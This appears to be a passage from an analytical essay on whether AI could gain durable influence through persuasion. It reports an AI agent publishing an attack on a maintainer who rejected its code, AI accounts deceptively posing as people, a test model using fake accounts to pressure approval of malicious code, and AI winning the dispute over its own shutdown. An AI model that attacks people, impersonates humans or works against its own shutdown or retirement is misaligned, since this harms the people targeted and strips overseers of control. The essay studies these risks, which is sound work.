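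The attack didn't get Shambaugh to accept the code, and the agent later apologised. One reason it failed is that he had an answer other programmers would accept. The project had labelled the task a "good first issue", meant for beginners to learn on, so a fast solution from an AI defeated the purpose. He also knew how such agents behaved and could spend hours that same day drafting his own account. Shambaugh calls the attack ineffectual but thinks it would work on the right person, and he warns that the next thousand targets won't be as well prepared.

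The post did take up many hours of a volunteer's time, and a few readers sided with the agent. One commenter wrote that the bot seemed to be correct.

It is not certain that the agent acted on its own. Its operator came forward anonymously and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it went up. They had mostly sent short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but none to attack anyone. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it soon stopped posting.

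Shambaugh argues that people stay honest because they fear for their reputations, and that an untraceable agent has none to lose. But an accuser with no reputation is also less effective. A complaint of prejudice from a respected programmer would have been much harder to dismiss.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 on a test in which a model used fake accounts to press a maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

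An AI may be more persuasive if it hides that it is an AI. The little evidence for this comes from the abandoned Reddit experiment, in which researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on a forum where people post opinions and say whether a reply has changed their mind. The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch reports that they did better than about 98% of the forum's users, whereas contractors in OpenAI's own tests had rated the same model's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile.

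The researchers never formally published these results, and people on that forum are unusually willing to change their minds. Hiding authorship is also risky. When the forum's users learned of the deception, they argued about that instead of the original topics, and the researchers dropped the study. To have lasting influence, an AI would have to keep its authorship hidden for years.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

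An AI may not have to argue for itself if people will argue for it. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company soon restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) says that some of these customers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their complaints directly shaped the next two versions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

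Many of the protesters valued the model as more than a useful tool. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, for instance as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for things like work.

OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in January 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This made the campaign look smaller than it was, because only paying users could choose the model, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was still a very large number of people. The campaigners presented the decision as a broken promise rather than a product change. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called it a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February anyway.

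The two rounds probably ended differently because OpenAI gave way on the main complaint between them, by making its newer models friendlier and letting users adjust their warmth, much as the quarry company might pipe in clean water. Most users then had little reason to object, and only the most devoted still did. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some of them tried to make replacements.

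OpenAI also had its own frame. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that the company had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. On that view, users' devotion was a reason to retire GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's similar warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead people to oppose its retirement.

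Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned any of this. OpenAI had rolled back an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, so the model's appeal probably came from training it to please people. That is closer to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe than to Bostrom's scheming manipulator. The campaign is also some evidence that AI can attract committed human allies without trying. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from its first eight months, and many demanded general rules for how companies change and retire models.

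The allies still lacked leverage. They could complain and cancel their subscriptions, but OpenAI owned the model and decided who could use it. By late September 2025, the company was already moving some emotional conversations to a different model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o.

### Rivals with AI of their own

Opponents can use AI too. A simple formula from the economics of contests gives a side with strength *a*, facing an opponent with strength *b*, a chance of winning of

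*a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the villagers' AI advocate is ten times as strong as the quarry company's human lawyers. If the judge hears the case, the villagers have a 10/11, or 91%, chance of winning. If the company then hires an AI eight times as strong as those lawyers, the villagers' chance falls to 10/18, or 56%. The judge is still only 40% likely to hear the case, and if he doesn't, the villagers' blockade still has a 5% chance of succeeding. The villagers' overall chance is therefore 39% against human lawyers and 25% against the company's AI, compared with 23% before either side had an AI.

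Access won't always be equal. A developer can use its best model before anyone else can buy it, and a rich company can afford to run a model for longer than a village can. A side that gets a better model first may also win disputes that are hard to reopen, such as whether to dig up an aquifer. But in most of these cases the advantage goes to whoever controls the AI. It goes to the AI itself only if the AI can pursue its own aims without the owner noticing, or if the owner follows its advice on everything.

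Rivalry would be a much weaker check if both sides used the same model. If the villagers and the company each asked a copy for advice, and the copies shared a hidden preference, they could steer both sides towards it, with no independent adviser to warn either side. A court or regulator could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, although models trained on similar text may have similar biases.

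### Whether the victories would last

Even an AI that won most of its disputes might not keep what it had won. Suppose that each year it wins a share *g* of the disputes it hasn't yet won, and loses a share *l* of those it has. The share it holds settles at

*g*/(*g* + *l*).

If each year an AI wins 20% of the outcomes it doesn't control and loses 10% of those it does, it ends up controlling about two thirds. That would make it extremely influential, but others could still combine against it on whatever mattered most to them. If it loses only 1% a year, its share rises to about 95%. So lasting control depends at least as much on how often people can reverse an outcome as on how often the AI wins.

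So far, outcomes have been fairly easy to reverse. The GPT-4o campaign won in August 2025 and lost six months later. Britain signed the Chagos treaty and then let the bill to ratify it run out of time. People can also switch an AI off, an option they rarely have against each other. MJ Rathbun's operator could shut the agent down without responding to its post. An AI seeking a decisive advantage would above all have to win the dispute over whether to shut it down, and its opponents don't have to let anyone else decide that.

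The need for enforcement limits an AI in a similar way. When a court rules or a legislature votes, people have to carry out the decision, and officials who think an AI has manipulated them can refuse. This obstacle could weaken as AI takes over more government work. If AI systems wrote the laws, advised the judges and ran the police, an AI that won an argument might no longer need people to act on it. It would still need the other AI systems to cooperate, and they might have different owners with different aims.

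Some decisions can't be reversed. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a GPT-4o supporter called BlueBeba proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. BlueBeba accused OpenAI of retiring the model as obsolete while treating it as too valuable to ever release. OpenAI could reply that a model can be both out of date and unsafe to release. But if it published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run GPT-4o, and OpenAI could no longer retire it.
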